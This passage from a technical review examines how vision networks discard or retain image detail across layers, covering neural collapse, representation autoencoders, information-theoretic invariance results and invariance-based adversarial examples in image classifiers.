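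R² also differs from mutual information because it gives more weight to large variations. If a patch consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1, a layer that keeps only the first number has an R² of 0.99, no matter how important the second is. In a simplified model where Spiridonov and colleagues could calculate both exactly, R² and mutual information ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons.

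#### From one layer to the whole picture

Each layer's score measures how well a decoder recovers that layer's input, not the original image. A late layer that passes on everything it receives can score 1 even if earlier layers have lost the position of a dog. Multiplying the scores of successive layers doesn't give the share of the image that survives, because one layer may remove variation that the next would have removed.

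A layer with a low patch score may still lose little information overall, because the decoder has only the output at one position. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a 3 by 3 convolution that moves one position at a time uses most input values in nine patches. With 128 input maps and 128 output maps, each patch is reduced from 1,152 numbers to 128, but the full set of maps stays the same size. In a ResNet, the shortcut also carries the block's input around the convolutions. A decoder with access to the full set of maps and the shortcut might recover much more, so a low patch score in ResNet-50 is compatible with the detailed reconstructions that other researchers have obtained from late layers.

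## What makes a network keep or discard detail

Spiridonov and colleagues found that layers with trained weights let a decoder recover their input about as well as layers with random weights, so training can't be the only reason detail disappears. A network's architecture, labels, training objective and random changes to its training images all affect which details remain. These causes overlap, but some experiments vary one while holding most of the others fixed.

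### Detail lost before any training

Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an untrained one. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, Badger searched for pictures whose activations at a chosen layer matched those of a photograph, in this case of a dalmatian. In the untrained network, the pictures recovered from deeper layers looked less like the photograph, and the dog's spots were gone by the third group of blocks. That group outputs more than 369,000 numbers and the picture consists of 268,203, so the layer was large enough to hold the picture.

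Even in the first group of blocks, the activations steadily approached the target while the pixels moved further from the photograph. Badger concludes that many different pictures give approximately the same activations, partly because pooling, striding and ReLU map different inputs to the same output, and partly because the layers shrink some differences almost to nothing.

To separate these two effects, Badger ran the search on simple untrained networks without ReLU, using a picture of 2,523 numbers. When a layer had only 1,000 or 2,000 units, the search never approached the original picture, however long it ran. When every layer was at least as wide as the picture, the search did approach the original, although it took longer in deeper networks. One such network could be inverted exactly with matrix algebra, but adding a little noise to its output moved the recovered picture extremely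 far from the original. Narrow layers therefore remove detail, while depth alone can leave detail in place but make it very hard to recover.

Training on ImageNet made reconstructions from early layers clearer, even for a Tesla coil, which is not an ImageNet class. Reconstructions from late layers didn't improve in the same way, and showed cartoon-like dogs with recognisable heads and nostrils but the wrong spots. Badger also trained a ResNet-50 to sort 10,000 pictures of random noise into 100 arbitrary classes, and its middle layers gave worse reconstructions of the Tesla coil than those of an untrained network. The improvement in early layers therefore depends on what the network is trained on. Badger judged a few pictures by eye, so the experiment shows the direction of these effects better than their size.

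### What labels make unnecessary

A label tells the network which differences between pictures it must preserve. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, worked out what follows if it preserves nothing else. For a picture x with label y and representation z, they use these definitions:

- z is sufficient if it holds all the information about the label that the picture does, so I(z;y) = I(x;y).
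- z is minimal if no other sufficient representation has less information about the picture, I(z;x).
- A nuisance n is anything that affects the picture but is independent of the label, so I(n;y) = 0.
- z is invariant to n if I(z;n) = 0.

They prove that every sufficient representation satisfies

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

Because the label y and the nuisance n are independent, the information z contains about the two together is at least I(z;y) + I(z;n). But z depends on them only through the picture x, so this sum cannot exceed I(z;x). Since z is sufficient, I(z;y) equals I(x;y), and rearranging gives the result, I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

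In the example of the four beagle and bus photographs, the label accounts for 1 bit. A representation with a separate number for each photograph has 2 bits, so up to 1 bit can be about direction. A representation that records only the class has no bits left for direction.

The converse also holds when the picture fully determines the label. If a sufficient representation contains more information than the label requires, some nuisance always accounts for the excess. A sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive to nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal.

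The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training produces a minimal representation. Achille and Soatto show that one would result from minimising

H(y|z) + βI(z;x)

as β approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss corresponds to the first term alone. They argue that narrow layers, noise such as dropout, and limits on the information stored in the weights have an effect similar to the second term. i-RevNet shows that a network can classify well without this effect, since its hidden layers are sufficient but keep the whole picture.

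The definition of a nuisance is also stricter than the everyday meaning. If dogs appear on grass more often than buses do, the grass is informative about the label, so it isn't a nuisance and the theorem gives no reason for the network to discard it. The theorem also depends on I(z;x) being a meaningful quantity, but for a network without noise it is either infinite or fixed by the number of pictures in the dataset.

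### Neural collapse

A network's training loss can keep falling after it classifies every training picture correctly, because larger logits push the probability of the correct class closer to 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late period. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and tracked the penultimate layer's features for the training pictures. Four changes occurred together, which they call neural collapse:

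- The features of all pictures in a class converge to the mean for that class.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

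Decoders have recovered colours, textures and backgrounds from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, so the first change was incomplete in those networks. If it were complete, the penultimate layer could produce only 1,000 different lists of numbers, and every image of a beagle would give the same reconstruction.

Part of the explanation is that Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training pictures. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurement on new pictures and found that the features of those pictures did not collapse. Larger training sets brought the features of new pictures closer to collapse but moved those of training pictures further from it. Papyan and colleagues' experiments also favoured collapse because they used no data augmentation and only 600 ImageNet pictures per class,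 about half the usual number.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, also note that practical networks typically approach collapse without reaching it, for example because the last layers cannot arbitrarily rearrange the features they receive. The theories that predict exact collapse usually treat each picture's features as free to take any value, which leaves the picture itself out of the analysis.

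A decoder can recover a detail from a small remaining difference in the features. Suppose the mean features of dogs and buses lie 1 unit apart, and those of left-facing and right-facing dogs lie 0.001 apart. The variance within the dog class is then about a millionth of the variance between classes. A graph of collapse would show almost no variance within the class, even though left-facing and right-facing dogs still have different features.

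Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that such differences survive in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features appeared to collapse into five clusters. A standard algorithm, given no further labels, then found two smaller clusters within each one. These matched the original classes so well that a linear probe trained on them classified new pictures into the ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

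This resolves the conflict even for training pictures. It doesn't show that every detail survives, since the difference between an aeroplane and a dog is much larger than the difference between two patterns of spots. Hui and colleagues also found that in some settings, stronger collapse made the penultimate features less useful for other tasks. We would expect this if collapse makes details unrelated to the labels harder to read.

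### Which features training strengthens or suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how labels affect particular features. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify them by colour, shape or texture. Before and after training, they used linear probes to test whether all three properties could be decoded from the late layers.

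A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In a second set of pictures, where small copies of one letter formed a large letter, probes on the same untrained layer identified the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training made the property that the network had to name easier to read and the other properties harder to read, but probes still identified those better than chance.

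Labels alone don't determine what a network keeps. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could read colour much more easily than shape from the trained networks. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to read. The properties ranked in the same order before training. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable property was harder to read than in an untrained network, although it predicted every label.

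An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained a feature computable with a weighted sum, and the other half contained one that required combining several inputs nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied mainly on the easy one.

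The hard feature was then difficult to read from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But probes could still read a single input value from the same half of the list with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept some of the information used to compute the hard feature without keeping the feature itself in a readable form.

### Augmentation

Data augmentation creates nuisances in Achille and Soatto's sense. Random mirroring, for example, makes the direction a dog faces independent of its label. This encourages the classifier to give the same output for both directions, but its hidden layers can still represent them differently.

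Some training methods without labels directly train the representation to stay the same when a picture is altered. The vision transformers DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn by self-distillation, which trains the network to produce matching representations for differently altered copies of a picture. In *DecQ*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that this makes the representation less sensitive to colour and texture, and show reconstructions from DINOv2 with shifted colours and missing texture. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison changes how a decoder uses the encoder and keeps the alterations used in training the same. Training the same encoder with and without random colour changes would be a more direct test.

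### Patch tokens, pooled vectors and logits

Many vision systems now use encoders trained on captions or on unlabelled pictures. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with their captions. SigLIP 2 is also trained to write captions and to predict hidden parts of the picture, and it uses self-distillation. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

Reconstructions from these encoders usually start from all the patch tokens, which is a much larger representation than the one a classifier's last layer receives:

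| Representation | Count of numbers | Numbers in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| One pooled vector or class token | 768 | 196,608 |
| Penultimate layer of ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 150,528 |
| ImageNet logits | 1,000 | 150,528 |

The patch tokens contain as many numbers as a 256 by 256 colour picture, and each token belongs to a known position. A pooled vector has 256 times fewer numbers and doesn't store each position separately. An accurate reconstruction from patch tokens therefore doesn't imply that the pooled vector or the logits would give one. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) trains a decoder on a representation of intermediate size, in which each token stands for a window of patches.

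### Reconstructing pictures from frozen encoders

A representation autoencoder pairs a frozen pretrained encoder with a decoder trained to reconstruct images from the encoder's patch tokens. Zheng, Ma and colleagues introduced the method in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) to give image generators a better space to work in. They trained the decoder, a vision transformer, with a combination of pixel error, LPIPS and a discriminator. They compared three encoders with SD-VAE, an autoencoder built to compress images for the generator Stable Diffusion.

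| Encoder | What it learned to do | FID of reconstructions | ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | Match altered copies of a picture | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | Match captions, with several added tasks | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | Compress and rebuild pictures | 0.62 | 8.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the frozen encoders allow reconstructions as good as SD-VAE's or better. But FID measures only realism, which a decoder can supply from its prior. For accuracy, a better measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

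PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

in decibels (dB). A typical pixel error of 10% of the range gives 20 dB, and an error of 1% gives 40 dB.

The order is reversed when reconstructions are scored by PSNR. Wang and colleagues report 19.13 dB for the DINOv2 autoencoder and 26.90 dB for SD-VAE, which correspond to typical errors of about 11% and 4.5% of the full pixel range. PSNR penalises a decoder for drawing sharp texture in slightly the wrong place, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Images decoded from DINOv2 tokens show the right scene convincingly but get many of the fine details wrong.

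Giving the decoder access to earlier layers improves reconstruction. Wang and colleagues added eight tokens that collect detail from four earlier points in the frozen DINOv2, which raised the PSNR to 22.76 dB. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) treats the representation as spread over all layers and averages several of them, and *Beyond the Last Layer* (2026) uses a learned combination of layers for each token. The encoder stays frozen in these methods, so the added detail must already have been in its earlier layers, in a form that was easier to read than in the last one.

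### Class accuracy and pixel fidelity across layers

Three studies from 2026 measured how well a linear probe could predict the ImageNet class and how well a decoder could reconstruct the pixels at different network depths.

*Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv3. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a large version of SigLIP 2, and *UniSpace* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller one.

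| Study and encoder | Class accuracy, shallowest to deepest | PSNR, shallowest to deepest |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, DINOv3 | 6.5% to 83.6% | 40.95 to 28.09 dB |
| Tong and colleagues, large SigLIP 2 | 12.8% to 86.3% | 29.6 to 20.9 dB |
| Yan and colleagues, smaller SigLIP 2 | 0.93% to 81.29% | 39.29 to 20.96 dB |

In all three encoders, the class becomes easier to read with depth and the pixels harder. The PSNR values in different rows aren't comparable, because each study used its own decoder. Lei and colleagues tested a small decoder on the same few pictures they had fitted it to. It could partly memorise them, so its 28.09 dB probably overstates what could be recovered from a new picture. The decline within that row is still informative, because every layer had the same advantage.

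Tong and colleagues point out that their results depend on the pictures used to train the decoder, and that more or better-chosen pictures can reduce the loss. The curves therefore measure the information that particular decoders can use.

### Limited capacity or selective suppression

A late layer might give poor reconstructions because the network cannot carry fine detail that far, or because its trained weights make the detail hard to recover. Yan and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing only SigLIP 2's patch embedding, the learned matrix that multiplies each patch at the start, with a random matrix. They left all the later blocks frozen and trained the same kind of decoder at each depth.

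Immediately after the patch embedding, images could be reconstructed almost equally well from the original and random versions, at 39.29 and 39.68 dB. After the last block, the original version had fallen to 20.96 dB and the random one to 24.66 dB, so the squared error with the random matrix was less than half as large. Both versions used the same blocks, so the blocks can carry more detail than they do in normal use.

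Yan and colleagues explain this as selective suppression. In their account, the original embedding produces patterns that the blocks learned to turn into more abstract features, removing irrelevant detail along the way. Random patterns don't trigger this processing, so more of the input passes along the shortcuts around the blocks. A simpler mechanism could also contribute. If the random matrix produces larger activations, each block's output will change them proportionally less.

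The random matrix recovers only a small part of the loss. PSNR still falls by about 15 dB from the first step to the last, compared with about 18 dB for the original. The random matrix also ruins the encoder's ability to recognise objects. The picture can be reconstructed almost perfectly from the patch embedding's output, so the loss comes from how the later blocks process that output, although Yan and colleagues call the patch embedding the bottleneck for reconstruction.

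Their next experiment is stronger evidence about capacity. They kept the original embedding and added a second one, trained for reconstruction. Each picture goes through the same frozen blocks twice, once from each embedding. The encoder reduces the second set of tokens from 768 numbers each to 128 and attaches them to the first set, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from both. The table compares this with an ordinary representation autoencoder:

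| Encoder | Original tokens only | With the second set of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 19.35 dB | 29.64 dB |
| DINOv2 | 18.86 dB | 30.84 dB |

With the second set, the typical pixel error falls from about 11% to about 3%. So frozen blocks trained for recognition can carry enough detail for an accurate reconstruction, if the input reaches them in a suitable form. But the second pass doesn't have to produce features for recognising objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether one pass through the same blocks could support both recognition and reconstruction equally well.

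Limited capacity is therefore not the main reason that fine detail is hard to recover from these encoders' patch tokens. This doesn't apply to a pooled vector or to logits, where the drop from 196,608 numbers to about 1,000 itself limits how much detail can be kept.

### Comparing training objectives

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* makes the closest comparison of objectives, between SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The two have the same architecture and learned from different subsets of the same large collection of web pictures. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with captions, while SigLIP 2 also learned the added tasks. For each encoder, the researchers trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to reconstruct the image from the last layer's patch tokens, minimising squared pixel error.

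SigLIP 2 gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, from 224 to 512 pixels across, and did so far too consistently for the differences to be due to chance. But the score measures how similar the original and the reconstruction are in CLIP's or SigLIP 2's representation, not whether their pixels match. And because SigLIP 2 added several training tasks at once, the comparison can't show which of them preserved the detail.

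The SigLIP 2 tokens kept colour in a particularly orderly form. A single rotation-like matrix, fitted on 1,024 photographs, predicts how a token changes when the red and blue in a picture are swapped. Applying this matrix to the tokens of new photographs and decoding them gave almost the same picture as swapping the colours in the pixels before encoding. An encoder trained partly to match captions can therefore retain colour that captions would rarely mention.

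The same work ranks a wider range of encoders and concludes that training objectives based on the picture itself preserve more detail than matching pictures to captions. This evidence is weaker because the encoders also differ in resolution. The CLIP models received pictures 224 pixels across, DINOv2 received 518, and SAM, which learned to outline objects, received 1,024. Higher resolution improved reconstructions even when the encoder's design and objective stayed the same.

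MAE's low FID in Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggests the same thing, and the encoders there were similar in size and had the same type of decoder. Of the three, only MAE was trained mainly to predict pixels. It also had the lowest class accuracy, which fits a trade-off between the two goals, although the encoders had learned from different data.

The reconstruction method can also affect such rankings. When Onoo and colleagues searched for pictures matching CLIP's activations, using an untrained image-generating network as the prior, they often got a patch of a single colour at every depth. Trained decoders recover recognisable pictures from CLIP, so the failure came from the search, not from missing information.

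Comparisons with ordinary supervised classifiers are less direct. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* cites earlier work in which supervised networks concentrated class information in their deeper layers, while self-supervised networks spread different properties across their layers. But neither the paper's own ranking nor Zheng and colleagues' comparison includes an encoder trained on class labels, so neither can show how much more detail DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 keeps than a classifier of the same size.

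## Classifiers that ignore changes people find decisive

A classifier has to ignore many differences between pictures, such as the angle of a beagle's head, but it makes a mistake when it ignores a difference that would lead people to change the label. Jacobsen and colleagues call a picture that reveals such a mistake an invariance-based adversarial example.

### Too sensitive and too invariant

Write o(x) for the label that people would give picture x, D(x) for the predicted class, and G(x) for the network's response at a chosen point, which may be a layer, the logits or the class. An altered picture x* can then reveal two kinds of mistake:

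| Kind of example | Label people give | Network's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation-based | Stays the same: o(x*) = o(x) | Changes: D(x*) ≠ D(x) |
| Invariance-based | Changes: o(x*) ≠ o(x) | Stays the same: G(x*) = G(x) |

The same picture can be an example of both failures, depending on what we compare it with. Suppose a picture looks like a bus but has the same logits as a particular beagle photograph. If we compare it with an ordinary photograph of that bus, the network has reacted to a change people can't see. It has also ignored a change anyone would notice, since the beagle photograph gives the same logits.

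A network can be far too invariant and still classify every test image correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with points in 100 dimensions that lie on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. One classifier computes a point's distance from the centre from only 99 of its coordinates. It is always right on test data, because leaving out one coordinate hardly changes the distance for a typical point. But changing the omitted coordinate alone can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

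### Swapping the logits of two pictures

Jacobsen and colleagues removed i-RevNet's final projection, its only irreversible step, and called the result a fully invertible RevNet. This network turns an image of d numbers into d output numbers. With C classes, C of the outputs serve directly as the logits, z_s. The predicted class doesn't depend on the remaining outputs, z_n, which are called nuisance variables.

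Each pair (z_s, z_n) corresponds to exactly one input, so keeping a picture's z_s fixed and letting z_n take any value gives every input with the same logits as that picture. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and 1,000 classes, that leaves 149,528 numbers free to change.

The ImageNet version misclassified 29.5% of images, a similar error rate to VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%) but higher than ResNet-50 (24.7%).

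To combine pictures A and B, Jacobsen and colleagues took z_s from A and z_n from B and ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

The resulting picture looks like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but produces the same 1,000 logits as A, so the network gives it exactly the same class probabilities as A. The swap also worked on handwritten digits.

The logits of the swapped pictures match exactly in theory, but may not when a computer calculates them. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that common invertible networks can become impossible to invert numerically, because running them backwards magnifies rounding errors. Running each swapped picture forwards again would show how closely its logits match.

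Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet-152. It can't be run backwards, so they took various pictures and adjusted the pixels over 3,000 steps to minimise the mean squared difference between each picture's logits and those of a chosen photograph. They again found pictures that looked nothing like the photograph but had nearly the same logits, so the problem isn't limited to invertible networks.

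This search is also an ordinary adversarial attack on all 1,000 logits at once. It could succeed because tiny changes to a picture of a bus change its logits a lot. The result shows that very different pictures can have the same logits, but not whether a continuous region of such pictures connects them.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for such regions. Their search starts from a source picture, such as one of a goose, and moves towards a target picture, such as one of a terrier. Each step removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction to restore any confidence lost.

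The experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet source pictures, with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the typical pixel difference between the final picture and the target was 0.8% of the range, which is hard to see. Along the straight line from the source to the final picture, the network's average confidence in the source class was 0.96. A small vision transformer gave similar results.

With an ordinary targeted attack, by contrast, confidence in the target class dropped almost to zero partway between the altered picture and a real picture of that class. The search shows that the region the network labels "goose" extends continuously from real geese to near-copies of other pictures. However, it preserves only the confidence in one class, a weaker condition than keeping all 1,000 logits the same.

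### Why the training loss allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. Minimising cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(y;z_s), the information that the logits contain about the label y, as measured on the training data.
2. A picture may contain several clues to its label, and some of them may be enough on their own.
3. Once the logits predict the label well from some clues, using the others hardly lowers the loss, so the network can leave them in z_n.
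4. If conditions change and the clues in the logits stop working, the network fails even though the picture still shows what it is.

The chain rule for mutual information makes step 3 precise. Because the network is invertible, z_s and z_n together contain everything the picture reveals about the label:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)

One can also divide the same total in the other order, starting with the nuisance variables:

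I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n)

Suppose that half of the pictures show a 3 and half show a 7, and that a coloured dot also marks the digit. If the logits record only the dot, I(y;z_s) is already 1 bit, so the shape in z_n adds nothing and I(y;z_n|z_s) is zero. But I(y;z_n) is also 1 bit, because the shape alone would identify the digit. Ordinary training gives no incentive to move the shape into the logits. On pictures without the dot, the logits contain no information about the label.

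The MNIST results fit this account. After ordinary training, the network's logits misclassified 0.39% of test pictures. A separate classifier trained on the nuisance variables, the part of the representation that the network ignores, misclassified 0.34%, so these variables were just as good for recognising digits.

Two other works support parts of the argument. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that convolutional networks are invariant to features that don't help distinguish the classes in a dataset. Step 3 goes further because it concerns features that would help but are redundant. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes representations (u, v) in which the class predictor depends only on u. Changing v altered the representation's invariance and what could be decoded from it but left every logit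 the same, so a loss computed only from the logits can't distinguish between such representations.

The argument shows only that training permits excessive invariance. The architecture and how easily the network can learn each clue also affect which clues end up in the logits.

### Penalising class information in the nuisance variables

Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to remove information about the label from z_n. They add a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from z_n. The new loss, independence cross-entropy, is

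min over θ, max over φ of [ −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ(z_s) + Σ yᵢ log qᵢ(z_n) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the nuisance classifier. The sums run over the classes, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities pᵢ come from the logits, and qᵢ from the nuisance classifier. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The nuisance classifier is trained to make the second term large by predicting the label correctly, while the main network is trained to change z_n to make this harder. In practice, the loss also included a term that encourages z_s and z_n to be independent.

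They prove that the logits keep all the information about the label that remains in the pictures after a change in conditions, under three assumptions:

- The nuisance variables contained no information about the label during training.
- The change doesn't add any.
- Knowing the nuisance variables doesn't make the logits more informative about the label.

The printed theorem equates the information in the logits after the change with the information in the original pictures, but the proof establishes the equality only for the changed pictures, which may contain less information. The proof also addresses only whether the information is present, and the network may still use it incorrectly when it picks a class.

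On MNIST, the new loss left the logits' error almost unchanged, at 0.38%. Replacing one digit's nuisance variables with another's now changed only the digit's style, whereas after ordinary training it had changed which digit people would see. A classifier trained on the nuisance variables now misclassified 27.70% of test pictures.

Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they had removed most of the label information from z_n. However, guessing would be right only about 10% of the time. To identify ten equally common digits from z_n with 72.3% accuracy, a classifier needs at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify the digit. So z_n still contained at least nearly half of the label information, and the theorem's first assumption didn't hold.

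### Clues that disappear at test time

The swaps use artificial pictures, so Jacobsen and colleagues also built shiftMNIST, in which an easy clue indicates each digit's class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. In the binary version, the clue is the position of a single added pixel, which the test pictures lack. In the textured version, each digit has its own type of background during training, but the test pictures pair digits and backgrounds at random.

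All the networks were almost perfect on the training data. The table gives their errors on the test pictures:

| Network and loss | Binary version | Textured version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

A classifier that used only the background would misclassify about 90% of the textured test pictures, so the ResNet was barely using the digit. In the binary version, both networks trained with cross-entropy did better than chance, so they must have used the digit's shape to some extent.

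For the same network, the new loss reduced the error by 22.4 percentage points in the binary version and 13.7 in the textured one. The paper reports larger improvements of up to 38% because it compares the new method with the ResNet, which also has a different architecture. Even with the new loss, the network got more than a third of the digits wrong in one version and most of them wrong in the other. The experiments tested the method only on digits.

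### How adversarial training can make it worse

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every picture within a fixed distance ε of a training picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this teaches the network wrong answers if people would label some of those pictures differently.

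Suppose that a picture has only two numbers, and that its true label is "positive" if the first number is above zero. The pictures (1, 0) and (1, 3) are both positive and lie 3 units apart. The picture (−0.5, 0) is negative but lies only 1.5 units from (1, 0). Now suppose that training teaches the network to give the same label to every picture within ε of (1, 0). With ε = 1, training doesn't protect the network against a mistake at (1, 3). With ε = 3, it covers (1, 3) but also teaches the network to call (−0.5, 0) positive. No ε avoids both problems, because the negative picture is closer to (1, 0) than the other positive picture is.

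Real photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also proved that finding a distance that always matches people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, a classifier would need only one example of each class, since a new picture would always be closest to the example of its own class.

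A classifier that gives every picture the same answer is perfectly robust to perturbations but useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a less extreme case, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most small changes in brightness don't affect it, but the rounding can make a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 4 identical.

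#### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match. It then made the original look more like the match, either by changing a small number of pixels or by changing every pixel by at most ε, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

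Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. They then checked how often networks agreed with people on the successful pictures:

| Automated change | Successful with people | Agreement of an ordinary network | Agreement of a network trained with ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
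| About 26 pixels on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The robust network did worse than the ordinary one in every row, though its training covered only changes of the size in the middle row. That row includes only about 21 pictures, so its percentages are imprecise. The ordinary network also disagreed with people on most of those pictures.

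More convincing evidence comes from a series of networks trained with ε from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people less often as ε increased. The invariance also extended beyond the training distance. A network trained with ε = 0.2 withstood only 6% of ordinary attacks of size 0.3, but it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples of that size.

They also tested a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automated examples with changes of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, where people had switched labels 88% of the time, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label stays right even when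 people would change it.

#### Features that are too robust

A network can become this invariant and still do well on test data if the data contains a clue that is both reliable and hard to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple case. Let z be +1 or −1 at random, and let a picture include two features:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign is the true label
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise

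In the real world, k is large and x₂ is almost useless. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual pictures, which can make k close to 1. If k = 1.1, x₂ gives the right answer about 95% of the time. An attacker has to move x₂ by at least 1 to change its sign, whereas moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label.

A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has about 95% accuracy on the dataset, even against changes of up to 0.99 in each feature. But an attacker limited to changes of the same size can always make it disagree with the true label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as a real example of such a feature, because in MNIST this number helps predict whether a digit is an 8.

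If researchers know which features shouldn't matter, they can randomise them during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this by rotating and shifting the digits as well as perturbing them. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

### Evidence from photographs

MNIST is unusual because networks can become robust to large changes in its pictures. Researchers typically allow much smaller changes to photographs. For CIFAR-10, the standard limit is 8/255, or about 3% of each pixel's range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even this limit allows changes that alter an image's correct label.

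The researchers attacked their best network with a standard set of attacks, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures. GPT-4 and three members of the research team then labelled those pictures. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these 727, a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network. The benchmark therefore counts some answers as errors even though people would also give them.

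This is evidence that a change within the permitted distance can move a picture from one class to another, but these pictures aren't invariance-based examples, because the network's output changed. The number is also rough, because the only human labellers were three of the researchers.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found something similar with ImageNet photographs. They used a robust network to design changes with a Euclidean size of up to 30, which shifts a typical pixel value by about 8% of its range. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

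However, the robust network's training used a distance of only 3. The experiment shows that a distance of 30 is too large for a network that should agree with people, but not that a distance of 3 causes the same problem.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested more directly how adversarial training affects networks that classify photographs. They mixed a source picture with two of the near-copies from their search and measured the network's confidence in the source class. Adversarial training raised the average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50. It lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59 for the vision transformer, although confidence in the source picture itself also fell. The harm that Tramèr and colleagues measured on digits may therefore extend to some networks for photographs, but apparently not to all of them.

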